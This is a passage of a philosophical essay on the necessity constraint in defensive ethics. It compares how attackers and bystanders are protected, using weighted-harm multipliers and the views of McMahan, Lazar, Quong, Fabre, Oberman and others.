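| Condition | Poisoner (multiplier 0.3) | Caretaker (multiplier 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing him is proportionate | 1 | 4 |
| Killing him is necessary, if restraint works with probability 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Killing him is necessary, if restraint works with probability 0.85 | 6 | 59 |

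Both columns use the same calculation, and before rounding up to whole people, each of the caretaker's figures is ten times the poisoner's because the caretaker's multiplier is ten times as large. So on this view a single necessity test covers everyone, and it is stricter for bystanders only because harm to them weighs more. Lazar suggests that passing the test might even be sufficient for a lesser-evil justification, but he leaves that open. He expects harm to a bystander to pass rarely, and only when it is very slight and the harm averted is very serious.

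Since the multiplier can take any value, the test also applies to people who are only partly responsible. Suppose the man at the valve is like the careful driver, and harm to him counts at half its size. Killing him instead of restraining him then adds 49 weighted units of harm, which is more than 40, so the rescuer may not kill him to save one person if restraint has a 0.5 chance of working.

### Less effective options that spare bystanders

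McMahan came to a similar view independently. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, he gives several counterexamples to what he takes to be the traditional understanding of necessity, on which a defensive act is unnecessary only if some alternative would cause less harm and be at least as likely to succeed. On that understanding, a defender never has to accept a lower chance of success to spare a bystander.

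In the simplest case, both options are certain to work. A victim can stop her would-be murderer by breaking his arm, or by a method that leaves him unharmed but breaks a bystander's finger. Breaking the finger does less harm, but McMahan thinks she should break the arm, because the murderer is liable to that harm, while breaking the finger would wrong the bystander. With the multipliers used above, she should break the arm unless that injury is more than ten times as bad as a broken finger.

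In the next case, two murderers are attacking the victim. If she kills them both, she has a 99% chance of surviving, but with a minor injury. Her other option would incapacitate them harmlessly and would certainly save her from any injury, but it would kill a bystander. This second option is more effective and kills fewer people, and the bystander's death would be a side effect, whereas she would kill the murderers intentionally. She must still kill the murderers. According to McMahan, killing the bystander is disproportionate because the bystander's death is not substantially less bad than her own, and a proportionate option is always morally better than a disproportionate one.

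That explanation doesn't apply when both options are proportionate. Suppose ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party could kill all ten attackers, which has a 99% chance of saving all 100. Or he could kill one attacker in a way that is certain to save all 100 but will also kill two bystanders. Killing two bystanders is plausibly proportionate to saving 100 people, but McMahan thinks the third party must kill the ten attackers and accept a 1% chance that the rescue will fail.

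The weights from the gas example give the same answer. The ten attackers' deaths count as 300, while the deaths of one attacker and two bystanders count as 630. The option that kills the bystanders therefore does 330 more units of weighted harm, and its extra 1% chance of saving 100 people is worth only 100. But if killing the ten attackers had only a 96% chance of saving everyone, the other option's extra 4% would be worth 400, and that option would pass.

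McMahan argues that people should sometimes harm a bystander even when they have a liability justification for harming an attacker, though these cases might suggest that harming bystanders should always be a last resort. In his case Kill or Bruise, a victim can either kill an attacker or give a bystander a painful bruise, where Tomlin's similar case has a scratch. He thinks the victim clearly ought to bruise the bystander. Weighted harm explains this, since even a tripled bruise is trivial next to 30 for the attacker's death.

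The same weights also imply that the victim would have to break as many as four of a bystander's ribs, at 6 each, rather than kill the man who is trying to murder her, whose death counts as 30. Some people will think that a stranger should not have to bear this for a murderer's sake. They can avoid the conclusion by lowering the murderer's multiplier or raising the stranger's, but they also have to check what the new figures imply in other cases. For instance, if a murderer's death counts for much less than 30, killing him becomes easier to justify when restraint would very probably have worked.

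McMahan also describes a way to make these comparisons without numbers. Suppose the victim can either kill her attacker and escape unharmed, or stop him without harming him but get a painful bruise. She isn't required to let him kill her, so she can ignore that possibility and treat the bruise as what will happen if she doesn't kill him. She may not kill a man to prevent a bruise, so killing him is unnecessary. Suppose instead that the harmless method would leave him able to break both her legs. If killing him would be proportionate to preventing that, it is necessary, although she could also choose to let him break her legs. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her would have to kill the attacker if both options were equally burdensome for the third party.

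With more than two options, the defender would start with the least harmful one and compare the others with it in turn, replacing it whenever she found a better one. McMahan sees a serious objection to this. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because a consideration may matter in one comparison and be absent from the others. The defender could then discard the best option along the way. This can't happen if every harm has a fixed weight, because each option then has a single total, the harm it averts minus the harm it inflicts, and totals can always be ranked. The objection therefore applies only if fixed weights can't represent everything that matters.

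### Whether one weight per person is enough

A single multiplier is too crude even among attackers. Tomlin describes a victim who faces two attackers and can make both give up by injuring either one. The first is liable to as much as 200 units of harm, and the injury would cause him 21. The second is liable to at most 20, and the injury would cause him 20. Injuring the second would do less harm, but Tomlin thinks the victim should injure the first, who would suffer only about a tenth of the harm he is liable to. On his view, the weight of an injury depends partly on how far it falls short of the most the person is liable to suffer.

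Tomlin doesn't think this shortfall can be the only consideration. If it were, the victim would have to inflict up to 180 units on the first attacker before inflicting any on the second. He prefers to count both the shortfall and the total harm, and he also cares how the harm is spread. If two attackers are each liable to 100 units, and a victim can stop them by inflicting 100 on one or 51 on each, he would choose 51 on each, although the total is then 102.

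In *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, Underwood (2019) makes a broader criticism of Lazar, which is that he compares only weighted harm and effectiveness. In Underwood's example, two hitmen are about to kill a victim. A defender can shoot them both, or free the victim by releasing a boulder that will break the victim's toe and kill the hitmen as a side effect. Shooting the hitmen avoids the broken toe, but Underwood thinks the boulder may still be the better option. Killing people intentionally is worse, in his view, than killing them as a side effect, and it may be reasonable to expect the victim to accept a broken toe so that the defender doesn't have to kill intentionally. He therefore prefers McMahan's formulation, which asks for the morally best trade-off without limiting which considerations count.

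Underwood also argues that minimising weighted harm gives the wrong answer in a version of McMahan's case in which the ten attackers are responsible for the threat but not culpable. He says that because their deaths now count for more, killing one of them and two bystanders does less weighted harm than killing all ten, yet the defender should still kill the ten. But which option does less weighted harm depends on the weights. If a bystander's multiplier is 3, killing the ten does less as long as each attacker's multiplier is below two thirds. Above two thirds, the attackers are close to being bystanders, and it is no longer obvious that the defender should kill nine more of them to spare two bystanders.

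Giving intentional killings more weight than unintended ones deals with the boulder case in a similar way. The idea of morally weighted harm allows this, so Lazar and Underwood may disagree less about which option is better than about whether the reasons belong in the weights. But the more considerations go into the weights, the less a defender can learn from the calculation, because he has to make most of the moral judgments, such as how much worse an intentional killing is than an unintended one, before he can fill in the numbers.

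The weights also depend on how sure the defender is that the person he harms is liable. In the gas example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the man at the valve is the caretaker rather than the poisoner. Averaging the two multipliers gives about 0.44, so killing him instead of restraining him adds nearly 43 weighted units, and the rescuer may no longer kill him to save one person.

Lazar argues that soldiers are usually much less certain than this. They often can't tell whether their war is justified or which enemy soldiers bear any responsibility for it, and killing any one enemy soldier does little to win the war. If soldiers had to pass the test that applies to self-defence in ordinary life, very little killing in war would be permissible. McMahan thinks the same principles apply in war and are just harder to apply there. Lazar thinks the necessity constraint must be more permissive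 in war, which would mean that something besides the moral weights of the harms can make it stricter or looser.

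## What else necessity demands when innocent people are harmed

In the gas example, the poisoner and the caretaker differed only in the multiplier, but they would also have different complaints if the rescuer killed them needlessly. The caretaker could say that she violated his right not to be killed. The poisoner's complaint is less clear, because he is liable, and killing him to save a life may be well within the limit of his liability. Philosophers who disagree about his complaint also implicitly disagree about how much better protected the caretaker is.

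### Whether unnecessary harm wrongs an attacker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case called Jump, in which a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. She has a gun, but she also has a parachute and can jump to safety at little risk. Both sides in this debate think she should jump, but they disagree about whether she would wrong the gunman by shooting him.

Internalists, including McMahan, think she would. They hold that a person can be liable only to harm that is necessary for averting a threat, so the gunman keeps his right not to be shot as long as the parachute is available. Bowen favours internalism because the alternative makes attackers liable to gratuitous harm. But if the gunman isn't liable and the victim shoots at him anyway, she is threatening him unjustly, and it seems, awkwardly for internalists, that he may shoot back in self-defence. McMahan and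 Kaila Draper reply that he is more responsible than she is for one of them having to suffer. The encyclopedia questions this, because neither would have to suffer if she jumped. Internalists could instead say that the gunman keeps his right but may not defend it by force because of his original attack.

Externalists hold that liability depends on what the attacker has done, not on what else the defender could do. On this view, shooting the gunman is wrong but does not wrong him. Frowe adds that an attacker is liable only to harm that is a means of averting the threat. If a victim has already swallowed a lethal dose of poison and there is no antidote, killing the poisoner would not save the victim, so on Frowe's version the poisoner is not liable to be killed.

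Externalism is least convincing when the attacker is blameless. Suppose the homeowner takes aim at the murderer's innocent twin, and the twin kills her when he could have stepped aside. He seems to have wronged her, and her heirs may have a claim to compensation. Externalists can say only that the killing was wrong, not that it wronged her.

Internalists and externalists disagree about how much of a right people lose by posing a threat, but a bystander like Billy has lost nothing. On both views, needless harm to Billy violates his right, and even necessary harm infringes it. Externalists think Billy can complain about needless harm and Andy cannot. Internalists think both can, though only Billy can also complain about necessary harm. The views differ on who can complain when a defender fails the necessity test, but neither makes the test harder to pass when the victim is a bystander.

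### A right to be spared at modest cost

Joanna Firth and Quong take a middle position. They think an attacker forfeits his ordinary right not to be harmed but keeps a humanitarian right, which nobody can forfeit, to be spared serious harm when others can spare him with little sacrifice. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, examines a later version of this view, in which Quong derives the whole necessity constraint from the duty of rescue. Even a convicted murderer has a right that others pull him out of a prison fire if they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Quong thinks an attacker has the same right against his victim, so defensive harm is necessary only if inflicting it is consistent with her duty to rescue him.

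In the case Fabre calls Two Options, Albert attacks Betty at a party, and she can either kill him or go home. Going home is only a small sacrifice for her, so on Quong's view she owes it to Albert to leave. If leaving were a great sacrifice, she could kill him without breaching any duty of rescue.

Quong's account covers only people who are liable, but extending it to a bystander shows how much more Betty must sacrifice to avoid killing a bystander than to avoid killing Albert. She has to make only a modest sacrifice to avoid killing Albert. To avoid killing a bystander, she would have to give up her own life on the usual view, since killing one innocent person to save another is disproportionate. Multipliers can produce an equally large gap, but Quong's account also explains it. The attacker has only a claim to rescue, which requires little sacrifice from others, while the bystander also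 has his ordinary right not to be killed.

Fabre objects that refraining from killing someone isn't a way of rescuing him. Quong replies with the example of a bodyguard, whose contract to make great sacrifices to protect a client also gives him a stronger duty not to harm her. He thinks this shows that a duty not to harm can rest on a duty to rescue. Fabre thinks the contract creates two separate duties. She compares it to deciding to rear a child, which gives someone a stronger duty to protect the child and a stronger duty not to hit him, without the second depending on the first. She also finds Quong's account incoherent, because it says that Albert has forfeited his right that Betty not kill him, yet has a right to be rescued that she can respect only by not killing him.

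Perhaps the ethics of rescue could still guide how much a defender must bear, but Fabre thinks it would need adjusting. Suppose Albert is drowning because he ignored Betty's warnings and swam in a stormy sea. Betty can save him in a way that is easier on her but hurts him slightly more, and Fabre thinks she may choose it because he was reckless. If recklessness reduces what Betty has to bear for Albert, his trying to murder her should reduce it too. A bystander has done nothing to reduce it, so this objection widens the gap between what Betty must bear for a bystander and what she must bear for Albert.

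Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, argue that Quong gives the attacker too little protection. In their case Conflict, Albert is trying to kill you while a trolley is about to sever Betty's legs and right arm. One button stops Albert by severing his left arm. A second button stops him by severing all four of his limbs and, through a separate mechanism, moves Betty out of the trolley's way. If Albert's only claim to his other three limbs is a right to be rescued, his claim is exactly as strong as Betty's, so you may press either button or toss a coin. Joseph and Pummer think pressing the second button is clearly impermissible, even if it would save Betty from losing all four limbs.

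Joseph and Pummer make the same point with a case involving only two people. Albert is trying to sever Betty's arm while a runaway trolley threatens her legs. She can stop him by severing his finger, but she would still lose her legs. Or she can press a button that severs his arm and also moves her off the track. Joseph and Pummer think she may not press it, though she may save her legs instead of saving Albert's arm from some other danger. So the right she would violate by pressing the button must be stronger than a right to be rescued. They explain that Albert forfeits his protection only against harm that averts threats he is responsible for or intends. If he were also attacking Betty in Conflict, severing all his limbs to stop both attacks would seem permissible.

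These cases also cause trouble for the view that each person has a single multiplier. With the poisoner's multiplier of 0.3, Albert's three extra limbs count as 0.9 of a limb, so the second button, which saves three of Betty's limbs, easily passes the test. Avoiding this result requires counting harm to Albert at 0.3 when it stops his own attack and at a bystander's rate when it stops the trolley. If Joseph and Pummer are right, Albert is in effect a bystander to the trolley. Everyone then has a bystander's stricter protection against harm done to avert other people's threats, and attackers lose it only for harm done to avert their own.

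David Clark's alternative, in *The Demands of Necessity* (2023), bases the constraint on attackers' duties to bear burdens. It considers how much the attacker must bear for his victim's sake, rather than how much she must bear for his. The encyclopedia mentions the view only briefly and doesn't apply it to bystanders, but it extends to them fairly easily. A bystander has no special duty to the victim, and at most the ordinary duty to help when the burden is modest, which might require him to accept a bruise but not a broken arm. That would support McMahan's verdict that the victim should bruise a bystander rather than kill her attacker, and would avoid the uncomfortable implication of the earlier weights that she should break four of a bystander's ribs.

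### Attackers who can't complain

In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) gives culpable attackers less protection than Firth and Quong do. Suppose Frank is trying to kill you because he doesn't like your nose. You could stop him with a taser just as easily as with a revolver, but you shoot him in the chest. If Frank objects as he dies that you could have done something less drastic, Steinhoff thinks "Look who's talking" is a fair reply. By attacking you without justification, Frank has forfeited his right against some unnecessary force as well as against necessary force. Steinhoff bases this on reciprocity, an idea he finds in Kant, and admits that he has no conclusive argument for it. He doesn't apply it to innocent aggressors such as the homeowner, who forfeit only their rights against necessary force.

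He still thinks shooting Frank is unjustified, because someone's lack of a right against being harmed does not by itself justify harming them. A shopkeeper might tell a celebrity that she may smash his window whenever she likes. If she knows that his insane brother will kill 100 people when she does, smashing it would be wrong, though it would not wrong the shopkeeper. Similarly, under German law, a defender who uses too much force out of fear and confusion is not justified but normally owes the aggressor no compensation.

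If Frank has no complaint, something else must explain the necessity constraint. Steinhoff argues that defenders must take fair precautions against violating the rights of the innocent. On his view, the constraint's purpose is to reduce the chance that a defender will needlessly harm other innocent people, and it protects culpable attackers only incidentally. He accepts that this is harsh on attackers. He denies, for instance, that a defender must use the least harmful means, or even the means she reasonably believes to be least harmful.

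In *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm*, a reply to the middle position, Steinhoff also rejects as spurious Firth and Quong's distinction between the rights an attacker loses and the humanitarian right he keeps. If Steinhoff is right about this and about reciprocity, necessity protects culpable attackers and bystanders for quite different reasons. It would then make sense to apply the constraint loosely when only the attacker is at risk and strictly when innocent people are. But Steinhoff doesn't say how much stricter it should be, and his appeal to a fair balance suggests that the defender's safety still counts for a good deal.

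### Earlier choices

So far the comparison has included only the options a defender has at the time of the attack. In a case called Damage, a victim can protect himself by stunning his attacker with a Taser or by shooting him dead, but he destroys the Taser. If we look only at his remaining options, killing the attacker is now necessary. Few people will think that he satisfied the necessity constraint by destroying the Taser.

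Daniel Schwartz argues in *Necessity Historically Considered* (2020) that the test should begin earlier. Historical necessity requires the defender to choose the least harmful means when he has a solid presumption that the attack will take place, which may be long before it does. If he expects the attack and deliberately leaves his Taser at home, he may already be in breach, and nothing he does later can undo that. The requirement is less plausible if keeping the milder option available would be expensive or burdensome.

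Schwartz avoids the harsh conclusion that a victim who forgot this duty must let himself be killed. He distinguishes excessive harm, which is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, from wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable. He thinks excessive harm is generally less bad, so the victim in Damage may kill his attacker as the lesser evil.

Jonas Haeg's *Necessity Over Time* (2025), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, rejects that distinction. Haeg argues that third parties have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. He also thinks the victim in Damage could kill several murderous attackers, even though that would not be the lesser evil. He proposes two standards. Defence against culpable threateners has to meet only an ahistorical standard, which ignores what the defender did earlier. Defence against non-culpable threateners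 has to meet the historical standard, though failing it makes the defence harder to justify, not impermissible.

Fabre reaches similar verdicts by a different argument. She discusses Dangerous Party, a case in which Betty learns that Albert will assault her if she goes to a party, and that she will be able to survive only by killing him. She goes anyway. Fabre and Quong agree that Betty doesn't wrong Albert when she kills him. Otherwise, women who kill abusive partners in self-defence would wrong those partners whenever they could have avoided provoking their anger. Quong compares Albert to a kidnapper who tells parents that it is up to them whether their child dies. Perhaps they should pay the ransom, but the kidnapper can't claim that they owe it to him, because he is the one endangering the child. Albert likewise can't claim that Betty owes it to him to stay at home.

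Fabre thinks this argument proves more than Quong wants. In Two Options, Albert also chooses, at each stage, whether to cross the room, draw his gun and fire it. So he can't demand that Betty leave the party, and she doesn't wrong him if she stays and kills him. (The argument doesn't apply once he has done something he can't stop, such as firing the gun. Fabre also leaves open whether Betty would be justified all things considered.)

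Fabre's verdict changes if Albert is blameless. Suppose Betty has an identical twin, Carla, who has threatened to kill Albert, and he has no idea that Betty exists. Betty knows that he will mistake her for Carla and attack her, there is no time to warn him, and she would lose very little by staying at home. If she goes to the party and then kills him in self-defence, Fabre is confident that she wrongs him. Fabre argues that people owe it to one another not to expose others to the risk of doing something terrible by mistake, with the harm and remorse that follow.

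Fabre and Haeg discuss people who pose threats, and Schwartz states his principle as a rule for thwarting attacks. None of this establishes a rule about bystanders, but extending Haeg's view to them seems natural. If past choices count when the person a defender kills was blamelessly trying to kill her, they should surely count when he was doing nothing. The kidnapper argument doesn't apply to a bystander, since he isn't making anyone else's choice for them.

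Suppose Victor expects Andy's attack and owns a Taser that would stop Andy without endangering anybody else, but he leaves it at home and takes a grenade. When Andy attacks, only the grenade will save Victor's life, and it will break Billy's arm. On Haeg's view, Andy can't object that Victor should have brought the Taser. Billy can make that objection if the historical standard protects bystanders. Throwing the grenade would then be necessary with respect to Andy but unnecessary with respect to Billy. No change of multipliers would reproduce this result, because the Taser counts as an option only in the comparison for Billy.

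How much this adds depends on how much harder a breach makes an act to justify, which Haeg's standard does not specify. Victor could probably still throw the grenade, since his death would be so much worse than Billy's broken arm. But he would have a weaker case for splitting the cost of the injury with Billy. Bazargan-Forward's argument for splitting it assumes that the defender is a victim of bad luck, and Victor could have avoided the problem by carrying a Taser.

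Schwartz's view gives bystanders less of an advantage, because it counts defenders' earlier choices against them even when their attackers are culpable. It is also doubtful that his lesser-evil argument extends to bystanders. If excessive harm were always less bad than the wanton harm it prevents, Victor could kill Billy to save himself. Almost nobody in this debate accepts that, except by appeal to a special permission to put one's own life first.

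Tomlin's *Making Harm Necessary* (2026) deals with third parties who limit a defender's options. The encyclopedia's one-line reference does not mention bystanders, but the example can be adapted. If a thief took Victor's Taser that morning, Victor was not negligent, and Billy can hardly blame him for the theft. Billy's complaint that the harm was avoidable is then mainly against the thief, and it supports making the thief pay for the arm rather than requiring Victor to give up his life. The case is different for someone who removed the safer options himself. That would include AI developers if they helped create the race they cite as their reason for taking risks.

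### Which alternatives count

McMahan's test compares different ways of reaching the same end. Frowe's Trolley Choice case suggests this is too narrow. Trolley A is heading for five people, and a passer-by can divert it onto a track where it will kill a workman. Trolley B is heading for five other people, and she can divert it onto an empty track. She has time to divert only one.

Most people think the passer-by must divert trolley B. But if the end is to save the five people threatened by trolley A, killing the workman is necessary, because diverting that trolley is the only way to save them. Killing him is also proportionate if it was proportionate in the original trolley case. Frowe and Kieran Oberman conclude that necessity must also take account of chances to achieve other ends that are at least as good. On this view, killing the workman is unnecessary because the passer-by could save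 five other people without killing anyone.

Oberman applies this to attackers as well. If a defender must choose between saving Alice, which he can do only by killing her attacker, and saving Vicky from a different attacker by making a loud noise, he has to save Vicky. In the abstract of *Killing and Rescuing*, Oberman says that even an alternative that saves different people from a different kind of threat can make killing unnecessary. Poverty and disease are so widespread that people can often save lives without violence, so a state might have to spend money on medicine instead of fighting a war that would otherwise be justified.

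The rule itself is therefore no stricter for bystanders, but combining it with the earlier multipliers gives them more protection. Suppose killing the workman saves five people and the harmless option saves fewer. If the workman's death counts triple, killing him has to save at least three more people than the harmless option does, so the passer-by must choose the harmless option if it saves at least three. If the person on the track were a culpable attacker whose death counted at 0.3, saving one more person would justify killing him. This result depends on accepting both Oberman's wider range of alternatives and Lazar's weights, which are separate proposals.

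*Necessity and Other-Defence* defends a narrower range. In its central example, two people are standing on trap doors above a crocodile swamp, each with a villain about to pull the lever. A rescuer can save either the first person, by killing his villain, or the second, by breaking the other villain's finger. Oberman would require the rescuer to save the second person, since both rescues save a life and the difference between them isn't worth killing for. The paper replies that saving the first person and saving the second are distinct ends, because the victims are separate people. If the rescuer always chooses the less harmful rescue, the first victim has no chance of survival merely because his villain is harder to stop, so the rescuer may flip a coin to decide whom to save.

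This reply is much less persuasive when the harm would fall on a bystander. According to the paper, fairness to the victims arguably outweighs minimising harm to *liable* people. In Trolley Choice, flipping a coin would give the first five a fair chance, but only by giving the workman a 50% chance of dying when nobody had to die. Someone could reasonably accept the coin flip for villains and reject it for workmen. The test itself would then differ, because it would cover a wider range of alternatives when innocent people are at risk. This is a possible position between the two views, but neither the paper nor Oberman defends it.

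The paper does widen the comparison to include what other people could do towards the same end. Suppose a man on a trap door can save himself by shoving a villain, but the shove will also knock over a bystander, who will lose two toes. Saving his life outweighs the loss of her toes, so the shove is proportionate. But if someone else can and will push the villain away without harming the bystander, the shove is unnecessary. Even if the other rescuer would cause a different bystander to lose one toe, the man may have to hold back, because that harm is smaller and both bystanders are equally innocent.

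The same rule protects attackers. A pedestrian may not blow up the careful driver's car if somebody else is about to stop it with spike strips, which would only injure the driver. The pedestrian usually won't know whether anybody will help, and may act on the evidence available. But if the pedestrian could persuade someone to use the spike strips, the pedestrian may have a duty to try.

The paper suggests that a victim may have to take some additional risk by waiting for help, depending on how badly he is threatened and how badly his own defence would hurt innocent people. He may sometimes have to do this to spare attackers too, but more readily to spare bystanders. For example, if a neighbouring country can stop an aggressor only by intervening in a way that would kill many civilians, and another country could stop it through diplomatic pressure, the first country may have to try to involve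 the second. The paper doesn't put a figure on the extra risk, but the victim seems to have to accept the most when the threat to him is fairly minor, and perhaps none when his life is in immediate danger.

### Compensation as part of the act

Bazargan-Forward argues that a defender who compared every option and chose well could still violate the necessity constraint later. Suppose the defender whose bomb broke a bystander's arm can afford to compensate him but refuses. Bazargan-Forward compares throwing the bomb and paying him with throwing it and not paying. Both save her life, but the second leaves the bystander worse off, so it inflicts unnecessary harm.

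The defender might object that paying harms her. Bazargan-Forward replies that this loss counts for less because she owes the money. This also explains why the argument doesn't require her to compensate a culpable attacker who survives the bomb. Paying him would make him better off too, but she owes him nothing, so her loss would count in full.

A more serious objection is that throwing the bomb and refusing to pay are two acts, the first permissible and the second wrong. If a man eats dinner and then drives home drunk, he did something wrong that evening, but there was nothing wrong with his dinner. Bazargan-Forward thinks the bomb is more like a meal at a restaurant that the diner doesn't intend to pay for. He may eat there, and he may leave without paying if he hasn't eaten, but he may not do both. Likewise, the defender must either refrain from harming the bystander or compensate him.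 Bazargan-Forward thinks it would be arbitrary to treat the throw as settled and blame only the refusal, since one could equally treat the refusal as settled and blame the throw.

That is not obviously arbitrary. When the defender refuses to pay, the bomb has already gone off, and paying is the only part of the duty she can still fulfil. If she threw the bomb sincerely intending to pay and changed her mind a year later, it is strange to conclude that she used unnecessary force. Bazargan-Forward accepts something close to that conclusion. He holds that there may be no fact about whether her attack was justified until the time for paying has passed, because her act is incomplete until then.

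His argument is more convincing when the defender has made it clear in advance that she won't pay. He holds that if nobody will be able to make her pay later, she may be liable to preventive force before she throws the bomb, within the usual limits of necessity and proportionality. The bystander could then stop the defender, even though this leaves her unprotected from the attacker. The attacker could not use this as an excuse for fighting back, since he can protect the bystander with less harm by ending his attack.

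Bazargan-Forward applies the argument to American air strikes in the Middle East. The United States has made "condolence payments" to some civilians it harmed, to express sympathy and keep local populations friendly, without admitting that it owed them anything. Where it had few ground troops, as in Mosul and Raqqa, most of the civilians it harmed got nothing. Bazargan-Forward thinks that strikes which self-defence could otherwise have justified will turn out to have been unjustified if the United States and its allies don't pay what they owe.

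The extra requirement to compensate matters most for injuries that money can largely repair. Compensation can't restore a dead civilian's life, although his family may still be owed something. It also doesn't buy permission to harm others, since even a fully compensated bystander doesn't get to choose whether to accept the bargain. On Bazargan-Forward's view, a defender's poverty doesn't make the attack unnecessary, because being unable to pay doesn't count as failing to pay.

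## How much greater the averted harm must be

The gas example assumed that harm to the caretaker counts triple, so if the rescuer had no milder option, she could kill him only to save at least four people. With a multiplier of 1, she could kill him to save two, and with a multiplier of 20, she would have to save at least 23. Much of the caretaker's protection therefore depends on the multiplier, and nobody has yet justified a value for it.

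Consequentialists think the harm averted has to be only slightly greater than the harm inflicted. Absolutists think some ways of harming an innocent person are wrong however much harm they would avert. Most philosophers who write about defensive harm accept a constraint against harming the innocent but think enough averted harm can override it. The amount required is called the deontological threshold, after deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

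Absolutists usually forbid only intentional killing, since few wars could be fought without killing some civilians by accident or as a side effect. Traditional just war theorists generally hold that killing civilians intentionally is wrong no matter how many lives it would save. McMahan writes in *Proportionate Defense* that very few people, even among moral philosophers, are really absolutists.

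### The ratios that philosophers give

Moderates say that the averted harm must be "substantially" greater, but many of them don't say how much greater. McMahan offers figures, though he warns that their precision is artificial. He supposes that killing five innocent people as a side effect of saving 100 would be proportionate and that killing six would not, and then considers killing five as a means. In a separate example, he describes a strike that kills ten civilians and saves twenty.

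| Act | People saved per person killed | McMahan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killing 10 as a side effect of saving 20 | 2 | Disproportionate |
| Killing 6 as a side effect of saving 100 | About 17 | Disproportionate, by assumption |
| Killing 5 as a side effect of saving 100 | 20 | Proportionate, by assumption |
| Killing 5 as a means of saving 100 | 20 | Clearly disproportionate |
| Killing 5 as a means of saving 300 | 60 | Perhaps disproportionate |
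| Killing 5 as a means of saving 10,000 | 2,000 | Permissible |

These figures put the threshold for killing as a means somewhere between 20 and 2,000 lives saved for each person killed, and McMahan doesn't narrow it further. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, he says that on the strictest defensible assumptions, killing one civilian as a side effect might require saving four, five or even more. He notes that people who discuss trolley cases usually assume that five is the minimum. But the original case has five people on the track, so it shows at most that five is enough, not that four is too few.

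When the harms and benefits differ in kind, McMahan declines to give a ratio. He asks how anyone could weigh hundreds of deaths against a better chance of preserving the political freedom of a much larger population, and suggests that such questions may have no determinate answer.

Rodin gives no ratio for intentional killing. He thinks someone may burn an acre of another person's land to stop a wildfire from engulfing five acres, but may not intentionally kill one person to save five. Life matters more than land, but Rodin thinks compensation also explains part of the difference. The landowner is owed payment for the burned acre, so his right survives in another form, but nobody can compensate the dead. Apart from fictional cases, Rodin finds it extremely difficult to think of any justified intentional killing of someone who was neither liable nor going to die anyway. Compensation is also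 impossible when the death is a side effect, so he concludes that the usual standards for killing civilians in war are much too lenient.

### What raises or lowers the threshold

The table shows how much depends on whether a death is a means or a side effect. Rodin's explanation is that harming people as a means treats them as instruments, and he thinks this also limits which benefits count. In his example, a surgeon has promised his wife to be home by six, and can keep the promise only by driving through town at 200 miles per hour. He may well kill a pedestrian, but he reasons that he could then use the victim's organs to save a dying patient. Driving like this is obviously wrong, even though one life would be saved for the one lost. If he were instead racing to fetch his wife for an emergency operation that only she could perform, the patient's life would count in his favour. Rodin concludes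 that the good an agent is trying to achieve can offset an unintended harm, but good that results from the harm itself cannot.

It also matters whether the agent kills people or prevents others from saving them. McMahan varies his example of the strike that saves twenty civilians. In the second version, the strike kills no civilians directly, but it kills ten enemy soldiers who are also medics, each of whom was due to perform a life-saving operation on a civilian the next day. Ten civilians die in both versions. McMahan thinks the second strike is proportionate because the constraint against preventing a rescue is weaker than the constraint against killing.

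Harms that come about through someone else's decision fall somewhere in between. Suppose an aggressor credibly threatens to destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon unless its victim stops fighting. McMahan finds it hard to believe either that the victim can ignore those deaths because someone else would cause them, or that they count as much as deaths the victim would cause directly. He therefore suggests giving them somewhat less weight.

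Preventing a harm usually does more to justify causing one than conferring a benefit does. Freeing political prisoners can help to justify a war's side effects in a way that making rich people richer cannot. McMahan thinks economic gains can offset economic losses to the same people, as when a warehouse owner loses a stock of weapons in a war that has greatly increased his sales. He doubts that economic gains to some people can offset economic losses to others, and thinks it even less likely that they can offset deaths. The type of loss also matters, since making someone suffer may count for more than taking some money from a person who will still be well off.

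Another factor McMahan lists is whether a harm falls on one innocent person or is spread over many. Using the earlier weights, fifty broken ribs are as bad as one death. But if fifty bystanders each suffer a broken rib, none of them has as strong a complaint as someone who is killed, which may make the harm easier to justify. Spreading also matters when the harms are the ones prevented. If harm to bystanders counts triple, simple addition allows a rescuer to kill one bystander to prevent just over 150 broken ribs. Most people would reject this, and a higher multiplier would only raise the number of ribs required. Rodin raises a related problem about liability. If a man makes a noise that irritates millions of people, adding up the irritation could make him liable to severe injury. Rodin suggests that adding up trivial harms becomes a problem when it changes the kind of harm that one may inflict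 in response. If so, it should be at least as much of a problem when the victim is a bystander.

Several of these factors can apply at once. Rodin describes a planner who foresees that people will die in collisions on a new road. The planner doesn't intend the deaths, other drivers' choices help cause them, and the road is only a remote cause. The people at risk also benefit from the road, and in a democracy they have some say in its design. When a bomb kills civilians, usually the only one of these factors present is that nobody intended their deaths. Rodin thinks it is a mistake to treat the two cases alike merely because both involve unintended deaths.

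### Whether the multiplier still applies above the threshold

Writers often fail to distinguish two views of what happens when an act passes the threshold. On the constant-multiplier view, harm to a bystander counts triple however much is at stake, and the threshold is just the point at which the harm averted equals the tripled harm. On the switch-off view, the constraint forbids harming the bystander until enough is at stake, and then stops applying. Above the threshold, further harm to him gets no extra weight.

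The two views can agree about which acts are proportionate and still disagree about which are necessary. Suppose four people are in the room filling with gas, just enough to make killing the caretaker proportionate. Killing him has a 0.9 chance of success, and restraining him has a 0.5 chance. Killing him does 98 more units of harm than restraining him, but averts 160 more units of expected harm. The constant-multiplier view counts the 98 units as 294, which is more than 160, so killing him is unnecessary, while the switch-off view counts them as 98, so killing him is necessary.

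The next table shows how many people must be in the room before the rescuer may kill the caretaker, assuming that killing him must be both proportionate and necessary.

| Chance that restraint works | Constant multiplier | Switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 59 | 20 |

The claim that necessity is stricter for bystanders therefore depends on which view is right. On the constant-multiplier view, the caretaker's right makes every additional injury harder to justify. On the switch-off view, his right makes the proportionality test stricter, but once the rescuer passes that test, the necessity test protects him no more than a consequentialist would. He is still better protected than the poisoner, whose injuries are given less than full weight, but the gap is much smaller than on the constant-multiplier view.

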